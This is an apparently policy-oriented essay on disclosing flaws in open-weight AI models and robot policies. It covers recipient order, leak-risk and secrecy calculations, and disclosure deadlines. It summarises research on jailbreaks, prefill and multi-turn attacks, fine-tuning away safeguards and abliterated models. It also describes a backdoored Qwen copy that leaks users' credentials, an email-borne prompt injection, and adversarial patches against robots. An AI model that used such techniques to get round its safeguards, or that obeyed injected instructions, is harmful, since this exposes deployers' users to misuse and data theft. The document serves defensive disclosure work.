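*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan for handling flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. This makes sense when everyone else is waiting for the maintainers' patch. With open weights, other people may be able to protect users before the developer retrains the model, so the finder or a coordinator should also help decide who learns first.

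The order below suits a flaw in the official weights. An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them.

| Recipient | When to add them | What they can do | Main way the flaw could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original developer | As soon as the finding is repeatable | Confirm the flaw, advise users and train a corrected version | A general inbox that many employees can read |
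| 2. Hosting site | When the developer is ready to post a warning or replacement | Label or remove a version | A sudden removal that draws attention |
| 3. Makers of widely used derivatives | Once a test shows that their version has the flaw | Retrain, replace or withdraw it | Volunteers who discuss problems in public forums |
| 4. Inference providers | When a filter or setting would reduce the danger | Protect many customers at once | A new filter that reveals what it blocks |
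| 5. Large deployers | When they can take a useful precaution | Limit a model's permissions or keep people away from a robot | Internal warnings that reach thousands of staff |
| 6. Coordinator | At the start if several developers are affected or one has no channel; otherwise if the developer does not respond | Find contacts and keep everyone to one timetable | Onward sharing with many companies |
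| 7. Government institute | Early, if the flaw could help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack | Assess the danger and warn other authorities | Onward sharing between agencies |

Who should receive the report first depends on where the problem is. If someone has uploaded a malicious copy, the report should go first to the hosting site, because it can remove the file and the uploader may be the attacker. Reports of flaws in the serving software should go first to its maintainers. If a robot could injure someone, its maker and deployers need a warning straight away, even if the developer hasn't replied.

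Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose that every recipient has the same independent chance, *p*, of leaking the report. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one recipient, 13% with seven and 64% with 50. The 2% is only an illustration, and real recipients are neither identical nor independent. A company with a small security team may be safer than a volunteer project with a public chat room, and a Chinese company may have to pass the report to its government. But the risk still rises as recipients are added, which is why the finder should not write to every derivative maker on the first day.

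A recipient is worth adding if they can prevent more harm than a leak from them might cause. A deployer who could switch off an agent's access to email is worth adding for this reason. The maintainer of an abandoned derivative with a handful of users probably isn't, and can learn of the flaw when it becomes public. Once attackers know about the flaw, more recipients are worth adding, because a leak then reveals little and a warning can help more people.

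The finder can lower the risk further by giving each recipient only what they need. The developer needs the full attack to reproduce it. A factory may only need to know which model is affected and that nobody should enter the robot's reach. An inference provider can often start with the type of attack, and ask for examples once it has named a person who will handle them.

A finder who uses a coordinator can contact fewer people directly, but just as many people, or more, may eventually learn about the flaw. The finder should agree with the coordinator on whom to tell, and ask it to check with them before telling anyone else.

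For a severe misuse risk, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute may have specialists who can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. The finder should first describe the problem in general terms and ask for a secure way to send the details. They should also check any NDA, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the bounty agreements can prevent disclosure to governments.

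After 17 November 2026, all reports to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, must go through a new portal called VINCE-NT, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. CERT/CC will continue to accept reports through its own portal, but reporting there will no longer be enough to get CISA to act. The US government also has a vulnerability coordination programme called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government had promised too much for the programme, although it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The developer should still receive a report, even with these schemes in place.

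### What a usable report contains

A report has to stand out among many poor ones. Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can submit, after a flood of AI-generated reports of nonexistent vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how the limit stopped Bynario, an Italian startup, from reporting a serious flaw in macOS. Finders can't control such limits, but they can make their reports quick to check.

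The table shows what to include, using an imaginary jailbreak of an open-weight model as an example. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

| Item | Imaginary entry |
|---|---|
| Exact files | Hashes of the weights, chat template and accompanying code, with the download page and date |
| Settings | Serving program and version, temperature of 0.7, no compression and the developer's own template |
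| Seeds and trials | 100 requests, each run with the same three listed seeds |
| Success rate | 246 harmful answers in 300 attempts, or 82% |
| Baseline | 9 harmful answers in 300 attempts when the same requests had no jailbreak, or 3% |
| Severity | The likely harm, who could cause it and what access they would need |
| Other versions | Two of three popular derivatives gave similar results |
| Disclosure | Who else knows, and when the finder plans to publish |

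CERT/CC's form has fields for the product and version, and FLARE-AI has optional fields for reproduction steps and statistics, but neither has a specific field for a hash or seeds. The finder can put them in the description. CERT/CC's form accepts only one attachment of up to 10 megabytes, far too small for most models, so a hash and a link are more practical than sending the weights.

Along with the success rate, the finder should state what counted as a harmful answer and whether a person or another model judged it. The baseline in the example shows that the model already failed 3% of the time and that the jailbreak added 79 percentage points. For a robot policy, the finder should include both controls and the simulator's version, and state whether anyone tested a physical robot.

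An attack with a low success rate can still matter, because someone with their own copy of the weights can try it as often as they like. An attack that works 30% of the time would miss the 50% threshold in OpenAI's public programme, but if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Developers grade severity differently, so the finder should give the facts behind any rating. For a jailbreak, these include how much the model's answer adds to what a web search would provide, and whether a specialist has checked its accuracy. The finder can describe or redact a dangerous answer instead of copying it into the report. The report should never include illegal images.

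The recipient also needs to know whether the flaw is already public. The experts Longpre and colleagues consulted considered this critical for deciding what to handle first, but among the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about it.

The finder's first message to an unfamiliar address should leave out the working attack. It can name the model, summarise the likely harm and ask for a secure channel. CERT/CC's form lets the finder use a pseudonym and add private comments that CERT/CC will not pass to vendors. CERT/CC will share the finder's contact details with vendors unless the finder asks it not to.

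## Deciding whether secrecy helps when the weights are already public

Once the finder has chosen whom to tell, they have to decide whether keeping the flaw from everyone else does any good. Two arguments against secrecy are each right about some flaws and badly wrong about others. The first is that an embargo is pointless because no patch can reach every copy of an open-weight model. The second is that the safeguards in released weights are so weak that one more jailbreak is hardly worth hiding.

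### How easily the safeguards fail

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested nine ways of removing the safeguards from 21 open-weight language models. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them with harmless training data, and the ninth interfered with the model's internal calculations as it ran. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers dropped the limit.

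The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how fully a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Under the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. These scores are not attack success rates, and they don't show whether the instructions would work in practice. They should also be compared with each model's score before tampering, since Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 at that point.

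Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The best of them lowered the worst score by only 0.12, and it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a weakened attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One defence cut the score for that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. That could help a deployer whose training data contains a few bad examples, but a determined attacker would use the stronger attack.

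University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models tested as among the most popular open-weight models. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the 21 include several versions of the same model. In smaller tests, a 32-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 to 0.93, so being larger probably doesn't protect a model, although two models provide little evidence about the largest ones.

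An attacker may not need to train anything. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, studied attacks in which the person running the model fixes the opening words of its reply. They tested 50 models from six providers on 179 plainly harmful requests, many about weapons of mass destruction. They tried each request 115 times, five times with each of 23 attack methods, and counted an attempt as successful only if two judging models both rated the answer seriously harmful.

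For nearly all the large recent models, at least one attempt succeeded on almost every request. For the most resistant model, the figure was 75%. Some models were weak even without an attack. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once in 115 tries. Struppek and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would have required specialists in dangerous subjects.

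Safeguards can also fail over the course of an ordinary conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco. Single-message attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64% of the time. The conversation rates ranged from 26% for a small Google model to 93% for Mistral Large-2. Cisco attributes the differences largely to how much each laboratory prioritised safety, but the models also differ greatly in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. A language model judged the results, and Cisco sells the kind of protection that the paper recommends.

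Closed models have the same weakness. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, found success rates of 8% to 88% for conversational attacks on 15 closed models.

### Secrecy without a patch

The argument against an embargo is that secrecy is useful only because it gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. On this view, if no fix can reach the existing copies, secrecy keeps users ignorant without making them safer, so the finder should publish at once.

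Secrecy can help even when no patch is coming, because attackers can't exploit a flaw they don't know about. Publishing the flaw alerts attackers, but it also alerts deployers, some of whom can protect themselves by switching models, adding a filter or cutting off an agent's access to private data. Whether publishing helps depends on how likely attackers are to know already and how many deployers would act on the news.

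A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these two things interact for a flaw that lets outsiders attack other people's deployments. Let *S* be the number of deployments exposed while the flaw is secret, and *P* the number still exposed after publication prompts people to protect themselves. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already know the flaw. Assume that once they know it, they attack each exposed deployment at the same rate whether or not the flaw is public.

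The expected harm under secrecy is then proportional to *p* × *S*. After publication attackers certainly know, so the harm is proportional to *P*. Publishing does less harm once:

*p* > *P*/*S*

Suppose 8,000 deployments are exposed and publication would lead half of them to protect themselves, leaving 4,000 exposed. The threshold is then a 50% chance (4,000/8,000) that attackers already know about the vulnerability. If the chance is only 10%, secrecy does less harm, even though nobody has a patch.

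That chance rises as time passes. Suppose *p* starts at 10%, and the remaining 90% chance of secrecy decays continuously at 10% a month. After *t* months:

*p* = 1 − 0.9e^(−0.1*t*)

This reaches 50% when *t* = ln(0.9/0.5)/0.1, or after about 5.9 months. If the decay is 30% a month, it takes about two months. Because *p* only rises, publishing at that moment also minimizes total harm over time if the other assumptions hold.

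The least realistic assumption is that publication doesn't add attackers. It usually does, because many people who could never have found a method can use it once it is published. If publication multiplies the rate of attack by *k*, the threshold becomes *kP*/*S*. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result, each starting from a 10% chance that attackers know.

| Situation | Threshold for *p* | Time to reach it at 10% a month | At 30% a month |
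|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | 50% | 5.9 months | 2.0 months |
| Publication increases the rate of attack by half | 75% | 12.8 months | 4.3 months |
| Publication doubles the rate of attack | 100% | Never | Never |
| Private warnings have already protected 3,000 of the 4,000 deployers who would act | 80% | 15.0 months | 5.0 months |
| A filter is ready that would protect 6,000 deployments | 25% | 1.8 months | 0.6 months |
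| Only 400 deployers would act on the news | 95% | 28.9 months | 9.6 months |

An embargo can be useful even without a patch, as the row on private warnings shows. The finder or coordinator warns the large deployers in confidence, which reduces *S* from 8,000 to 5,000. Publication then helps less, because the people most likely to act have already done so, and the threshold rises to 80%. However, each extra recipient may leak the report, which makes *p* rise faster.

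If the developer uses the embargo to build a filter that many deployers will install, publication becomes more useful and the threshold instead falls to 25%. An embargo can therefore be worthwhile if it is used to prepare a publication that people can act on. It is hard to justify if nobody is preparing anything and the number of exposed deployments isn't falling.

The calculation leaves out other factors. Deployers take time to react, so nearly all 8,000 are still exposed just after publication. That makes immediate publication worse than the formula suggests, especially if attackers move faster than deployers. The formula also counts every deployment equally, although a flaw in a hospital's records system can do far more harm than one in a hobbyist's chatbot. And *p* treats attackers as a single group that either knows about the flaw or doesn't, when the danger depends on which attackers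 know. An intelligence agency may use a flaw against only a few valuable targets, while criminals may use it against any deployment they can reach.

A finder can only estimate *p* and *k*, but can check whether any plausible values would change the decision. They can also ask the developer or coordinator whether someone else has reported the flaw, and ask an inference provider to check its logs for similar attacks. Once there is good evidence that attackers are using the flaw, *p* is effectively 100%, and the only remaining argument for secrecy is that publication would lead many more attackers to use it.

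### How soon other people find the same flaw

The value of secrecy depends heavily on how often others rediscover a flaw, and two studies have estimated this rate for ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software makers, estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and Android, and found that 15 to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

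If either rate applied to the basic example, secrecy would be the better choice for years. *p* would take about ten years to reach the 50% threshold at 5.7% a year, and two and a half to four years at 15 to 20% a year. At the example's rate of 10% a month, about 70% of surviving secrets would get out within a year.

The two studies probably differ because their samples of flaws came from different sources. A private collection of exploits may contain mostly obscure flaws, while many people search popular browsers for bugs and report them to the same vendor. Neither study can count attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet, so the true rates may be higher. But some of the second discoverers were honest researchers, whose knowledge doesn't put anyone at risk.

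Model jailbreaks are likely to spread among attackers much faster than software flaws. CBS News reports that Mindgard completed its attack on Kimi 2.6 in a week and described the process as simple. Participants in the DEF CON trial produced jailbreaks in bulk. Struppek and colleagues trace the technique of setting the opening words of a model's response in advance to a 2023 paper and list several later papers on the same idea, so anyone who thinks of it today should assume that attackers have too.

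An attacker also doesn't need the finder's exact jailbreak if another method gets the same answer. The chance that attackers can already cause the harm may therefore be close to 100%, even if nobody has rediscovered its wording. Publishing a new method does more harm when the model resists the known ones. In the Struppek study, the best general-purpose method succeeded on 32% of requests to one of the more resistant models, while a method tailored to that model succeeded on 55%. Publishing the tailored method gives attackers something they may not have had, even though the general idea is old.

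The software rates may be a better guide for flaws that few people are looking for. An attacker is unlikely to guess a well-chosen backdoor trigger by chance, and fewer people test robot policies than chatbots. A finder shouldn't apply a single rate to every AI flaw.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a theoretical paper on software, supports the emphasis on rediscovery. It models a game in which vendors release updates, users decide whether to install them, and a hacker looks for flaws. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for an unknown flaw takes the hacker little effort. This is close to the result here, since attackers are likely to know of a flaw already when searching is easy. But the vendor in the game discloses a flaw by releasing an update, so users have a fix to install, which users of an open-weight model may not have.

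### Why publication may help defenders less than in software

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) gives the fullest argument against applying software security's disclosure practices to AI. It appeared after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Its critics also drew on that field, arguing that attackers would build such systems anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

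Shevlane and Dafoe reply that those arguments depend on facts about software. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves. Where these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

Their framework compares how much each side would gain. An attacker's gain depends on whether they would have learned of the flaw anyway and whether they have the skill to use what they read. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a published method but not to discover it. They are the extra attackers represented by *k* in the calculation above. A report with working code extends the zone to people with almost no skill, which is one reason to consider publishing only part of a finding.

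The framework's questions about defenders are whether they already knew of the vulnerability, whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Spreading a solution is hard with open weights because each deployer has to act separately. Some precautions take fairly little effort, though. Conley and Chang found that the success rate of conversational attacks on one closed model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode turned on. This doesn't show that the same setting would protect an open-weight model, but a deployer can test such a change without waiting for new weights.

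Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in software. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's trust in familiar voices. This argument is about research that makes a new kind of misuse possible, and it applies less directly to a flaw in one model that deployers can stop using. A finder will therefore get more use from their framework than from their overall conclusion.

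Secrecy can also make developers slow, which is an argument for publishing sooner. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to protect a vendor before disclosure. In their model, a vendor typically releases a patch later than would be best for society, because it doesn't bear all the costs of an attack. The prospect of publication makes the vendor work faster. When some users can protect themselves with workarounds, the optimal protected period is even shorter.

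Both results apply only partly to open weights. The prospect of publication can push a developer to train a corrected model or build a filter, but it has little effect on makers of derivatives who don't know about the flaw or no longer maintain their models. The point about workarounds is more useful, because many deployers will never get anything else. If a safe setting or an older version already protects most of them, a long period of secrecy is hard to justify.

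### When anyone can already remove the safeguards

An attacker who uses a jailbreak to help build a weapon runs their own copy of the model, so a filter that a deployer adds to another copy protects nobody from that attacker. Publishing such a jailbreak therefore has little direct defensive value. Whether publishing it does harm depends on what attackers could already do without it.

The marginal-risk argument holds that a finding should be judged by the danger it adds, not by the total danger of misuse. Anyone with modest skill can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model or download a copy in which someone has already done so. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, meaning one with its refusals removed. If so, a new jailbreak for the official weights gives little extra help to someone who wants harmful answers.

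Results from Struppek and colleagues mostly support this. They compared their attacks with three abliterated models, giving each request five tries, and those models gave seriously harmful answers to 78%, 92% and 98% of requests. Attackers who tried every method on the original versions succeeded at about the same rates. The researchers also defend publishing their paper, arguing that its value to developers and policymakers far outweighs the risk of misuse. That seems right for a class of attack that had been public for years.

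The same study suggests that a jailbreak, which leaves the model intact, may still give an attacker better answers than the uncensored copies do, because removing a model's refusals can also damage its answers. The study used another language model to compare the harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the answers obtained through the attack were rated better in 87% of cases, but for two Qwen models the abliterated version's answers were rated better in 86% and 92% of cases. The comparison was preliminary and didn't check accuracy.

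The evidence on tampering comes mostly from small models, and fine-tuning one of the largest takes expensive hardware and some expertise. Many people who misuse a large open-weight model will do so through an inference provider, where they can't change the weights. A jailbreak that works through the provider's ordinary service is more useful to them than a method that requires their own machines. Secrecy can help in this case, because the provider can add a filter before the jailbreak becomes public.

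Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of the marginal-risk argument. Researchers often say that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to what is already in print. If everyone reasons this way, papers that are each harmless can together give attackers a complete method. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

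The expectation that other people will publish a vulnerability is a weak reason to publish it first, because those people may be using the same excuse. The argument is stronger when the alternative already exists. No rule for researchers will withdraw the thousands of abliterated models (models modified to remove refusals) now available, and a finder who ignores them will overestimate the effect of publishing. But the finder should compare what those models can already do with what the new disclosure would make possible. An uncensored small model that gives vague answers doesn't make it harmless to publish a jailbreak that gets precise answers from a much more capable one.

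### Flaws that attackers can't create for themselves

The marginal-risk argument holds only if the attacker controls the copy of the model that does the harm. If somebody else is running that copy, the attacker's ability to fine-tune their own gives them no control over it.

#### Planted backdoors

ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored copy of Qwen that leaked the credentials of whoever ran it. An attacker who removes the refusals from their own copy of Qwen doesn't gain comparable access to other people's credentials. The finding is therefore important to potential victims, regardless of what attackers can do with their own models.

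A planted backdoor also changes the estimate of *p*, since the person who planted it has known about it from the start. If the backdoor is in a tampered copy and the official weights are clean, deployers have a safe replacement and *P* can be small. Both points favour an early public warning that identifies the file, perhaps after a few days for the hosting site to remove it. But the trigger may be known only to the planter, and publishing it would let anyone attack deployers who haven't yet replaced the file.

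A backdoor in the official weights is harder to handle because there may be no clean version to recommend. A public warning may also prompt whoever planted it to use it before deployers can act. The finder therefore has good reason to warn the most exposed deployers privately first, while the developer investigates how the backdoor got there and whether an earlier version is safe.

#### Harm to a deployer's own users

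Suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on open weights, and hidden instructions in an email can make it reveal another customer's records. To get those records, an attacker has to exploit the company's running system, because a copy of the model on the attacker's laptop doesn't contain them, even with its refusals removed. The calculation was designed for this kind of flaw. Whether secrecy helps depends on how many such companies would learn of a warning and could restrict what their assistants can read.

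Some harm to users involves no attacker. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards, with little loss of ability. After such training, the average score for harmful answers was 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers selected the most harmful of the settings they tried, so a typical deployer may do less damage. Still, a company that adapts a model to its own documents could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

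Keeping a flaw secret doesn't prevent the accidents it causes, because they don't depend on anyone learning about it. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework to unintended harm and point out that the remedy is often to repair the technology, before or after publication. With open weights, many of the people who could make the repair are deployers the finder can't identify. Prompt publication is therefore usually right, unless describing the accident would also show attackers how to cause it deliberately.

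#### Robots

Most robot policies have no refusals for an attacker to remove. Someone who downloads a policy can already make their own robot arm do whatever they like, but that gives them no control over an arm in a factory. With a printed adversarial patch, they could disrupt the factory's arm, so publishing the patch can add a real danger even though the weights were already public.

An attacker can still use the public weights to design and test the adversarial patch at home before taking it to the factory. This makes the attack easier to rediscover than it would be if the policy's weights were secret. But the attacker also needs to get the patch in front of the right camera, which probably limits how many more people could carry out the attack if it were published.

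Repairs to physical systems tend to be slow and expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a researcher who showed in 2003 that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. He said the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing. A robot owner may face a similar choice if the maker has to retrain the policy, test it again and have the installation reapproved.

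Robot makers often know who bought their machines, so they can warn many owners privately, which is harder to do for people who download a language model. A factory that gets a warning may be able to keep people out of a robot arm's reach the same day. If private warnings can reach most owners, there is a strong case for a short period of secrecy while the maker sends them. If they can't, and owners could prevent injuries with a simple precaution, the finder should favour a public warning that explains the precaution and leaves out the design of the attack. Robots that must work close to people, such as those in homes or care facilities, are the hardest case, because their owners may have no precaution except to switch them off.

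## Setting a deadline

An embargo needs an end date because, without one, a developer has little reason to hurry. Security teams designed the best-known deadlines for ordinary software. These are a useful starting point for models and robots, though they differ widely and two changed in November 2026.

### The clocks now in use

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor can't delay publication by not replying.

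Google Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, now follows a policy it calls "Full X", under which it publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026).

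Anthropic announced shorter deadlines the same month. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. Both limits were previously 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Anthropic will also turn to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30, and wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

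OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached or the vendor isn't handling the report diligently.

| Policy | When the clock starts | Default length | Extensions | Flaws under active attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
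| CERT/CC | First attempt to contact the vendor | 45 days | Negotiable, especially if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | Earlier publication, with no fixed number of days |
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | None for most software; rare exceptions for hardware | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
| OpenAI | No clock | Open-ended | Not applicable | May publish without consent |
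| Anthropic, reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Report to the maintainer | 90 days | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress | 7 days, plus 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | Report to the maintainer | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | As before | As before |

The two AI companies' policies cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software. They do not specify how long an outsider should wait after reporting a jailbreak of Claude or gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic handles reports about its own systems under a separate policy. The nearest precedent is CERT/CC's jailbreak case, in which most of the companies had 50 days.

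Google accepts that seven days is rarely enough to write and distribute a patch, but considers it long enough for a vendor to publish advice, such as to temporarily disable a service or restrict access. The seven-day rule can therefore be used for open weights too.

Project Zero's new rule currently gives some vendors more time before vulnerability details are published and others less. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes the old rule, under which the details came out on day 77 if the vendor patched on day 47, and on day 113 if it patched on day 83. Under the new rule, they come out on day 90 in both cases, so the faster vendor gains 13 days and the slower one loses 23. Once the limit is 30 days, the details would come out before either patch.

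Google itself would sometimes miss the new limits. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes flaws in Pixel phones that Google's Android team patched 71 days after Project Zero reported them. Under a 60-day limit, the details would have become public 11 days before the patch.

Finders also miss their own deadlines. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws, and gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. Its policy describes the deadlines as aims, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic considers reasonable than of what happens in practice.

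### Why deadlines are getting shorter

The main reason is that flaws don't stay secret as long as they used to. Project Zero and Anthropic both argue that if one person's AI model can find a flaw, someone else's probably can too. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported today "presents a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year".

Bug bounty programmes provide some evidence for this. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of the increase may come from people sending more reports overall, since the figure is a count rather than a rate. It also covers honest reporters, not attackers. Still, an increase of that size is hard to reconcile with the old assumption that a flaw would stay private for months.

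Patches also help attackers more than they used to. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the bug, because an attacker can see what the vendor changed. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that its Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch. Anthropic still waits 30 days for the same purpose, so the two disagree about whether the delay still protects anyone.

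This argument is weaker for a retrained model. Retraining can change billions of weights, so comparing the old and new models probably reveals less about a jailbreak than comparing two versions of a program reveals about a bug. A new filter or a specific warning could reveal more.

Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, goes further than either team. Hackaday reports that he treats any bug found with AI as public by definition. His policy suits common jailbreaks better than backdoors or attacks on robots, which others are less likely to rediscover.

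OpenAI started from the same expectation about AI but reached the opposite conclusion. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines "open-ended by default" because OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to repair. This helps a maintainer who is working on a fix, but users can't tell how long they will remain exposed. OpenAI gave this reasoning in June 2025, before most of the evidence of faster rediscovery described above.

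### Why maintainers object

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's public dashboard gives the clearest figures, which The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and the Atlantic Council both reported. The first column shows the latest figures available in June 2026, and the second shows those from Anthropic's November update.

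| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Between the two dates, total reports grew by about 149 a week and total patches by only 23. The drop in acknowledgements suggests that some maintainers may be struggling even to reply.

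These figures somewhat overstate the backlog of dangerous flaws. Maintainers had only just received some of the reports, and 3,225 of the November reports went to them without review by an outside security firm, so some of those may be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company removed duplicates from the November count, so the totals are not perfectly comparable and the real increase in reports may have been larger. However, a flaw counts as "patched" once a fix exists, even if users have not installed it.

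Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to The Decoder. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said security reports had doubled in a year. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline can push them to fix a bug that is about to become public before a more serious one that isn't. Some vendors might also stop trying if they know they can't meet the date. CERT/CC has long doubted that a deadline shorter than 45 days would help, since it considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet.

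Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. She didn't give the number of reports. Project Zero sends only flaws with substantial severity and demonstrated impact, so its reports are probably easier to act on than a large batch of mixed findings. Her evidence shows that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for some well-documented flaws, but Anthropic's figures suggest that they can't meet it for everything AI finds.

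The finder can reduce the burden and still set deadlines. Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and includes a proposed patch where it can. It sets no mandatory deadline for findings that nobody has reviewed, and one may start only when Anthropic confirms the flaw, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains. Automated tools can find jailbreaks in bulk as easily as software bugs, so someone who tests models this way should confirm and group the results before setting any deadline.

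*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give critical open-source projects a shared security response team. The team could help maintainers of model-serving software, but a hobbyist's fine-tuned model is unlikely to qualify as a critical project.

### Proposed deadlines by type of flaw

The deadlines in the next table are a proposal, not an industry standard. The last column shows which parts existing policies support and which are new.

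| Where the flaw is | Proposed deadline | What should happen by then | Support in existing policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 45 days, or 30 if serious | The maintainers release a patch; full details follow 30 days after it | Strong: CERT/CC and Anthropic use these numbers for ordinary software |
| A tampered copy | 3 days for removal and 7 for a public warning | The hosting site removes the file, and deployers learn its hash and where to get a clean copy | By analogy with the 7-day rules for active attacks; the 3-day limit is new |
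| Learned behaviour in the official weights | 45 days | Inference providers add filters, and the developer adds a warning to the model card and gives a date for any corrected version | CERT/CC publishes without a patch, and Google accepts other precautions; the specific steps are new |
| A robot policy | 7 days for a warning to owners if someone could get hurt, and 90 for technical details | Owners update the robot or keep people away from it | Several policies allow more time for hardware or difficult updates; both numbers are new for robots |

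**Serving software** needs no special treatment, because its maintainers can patch it like any other program.

A tampered copy needs a much shorter deadline because nobody has to write a fix. If the tampering was malicious, every new download may create another victim, so the closest comparison is the 7-day rules for active attacks. The finder should publish the file's hash by day 7, even if the hosting site hasn't replied, but doesn't need to publish the trigger at the same time.

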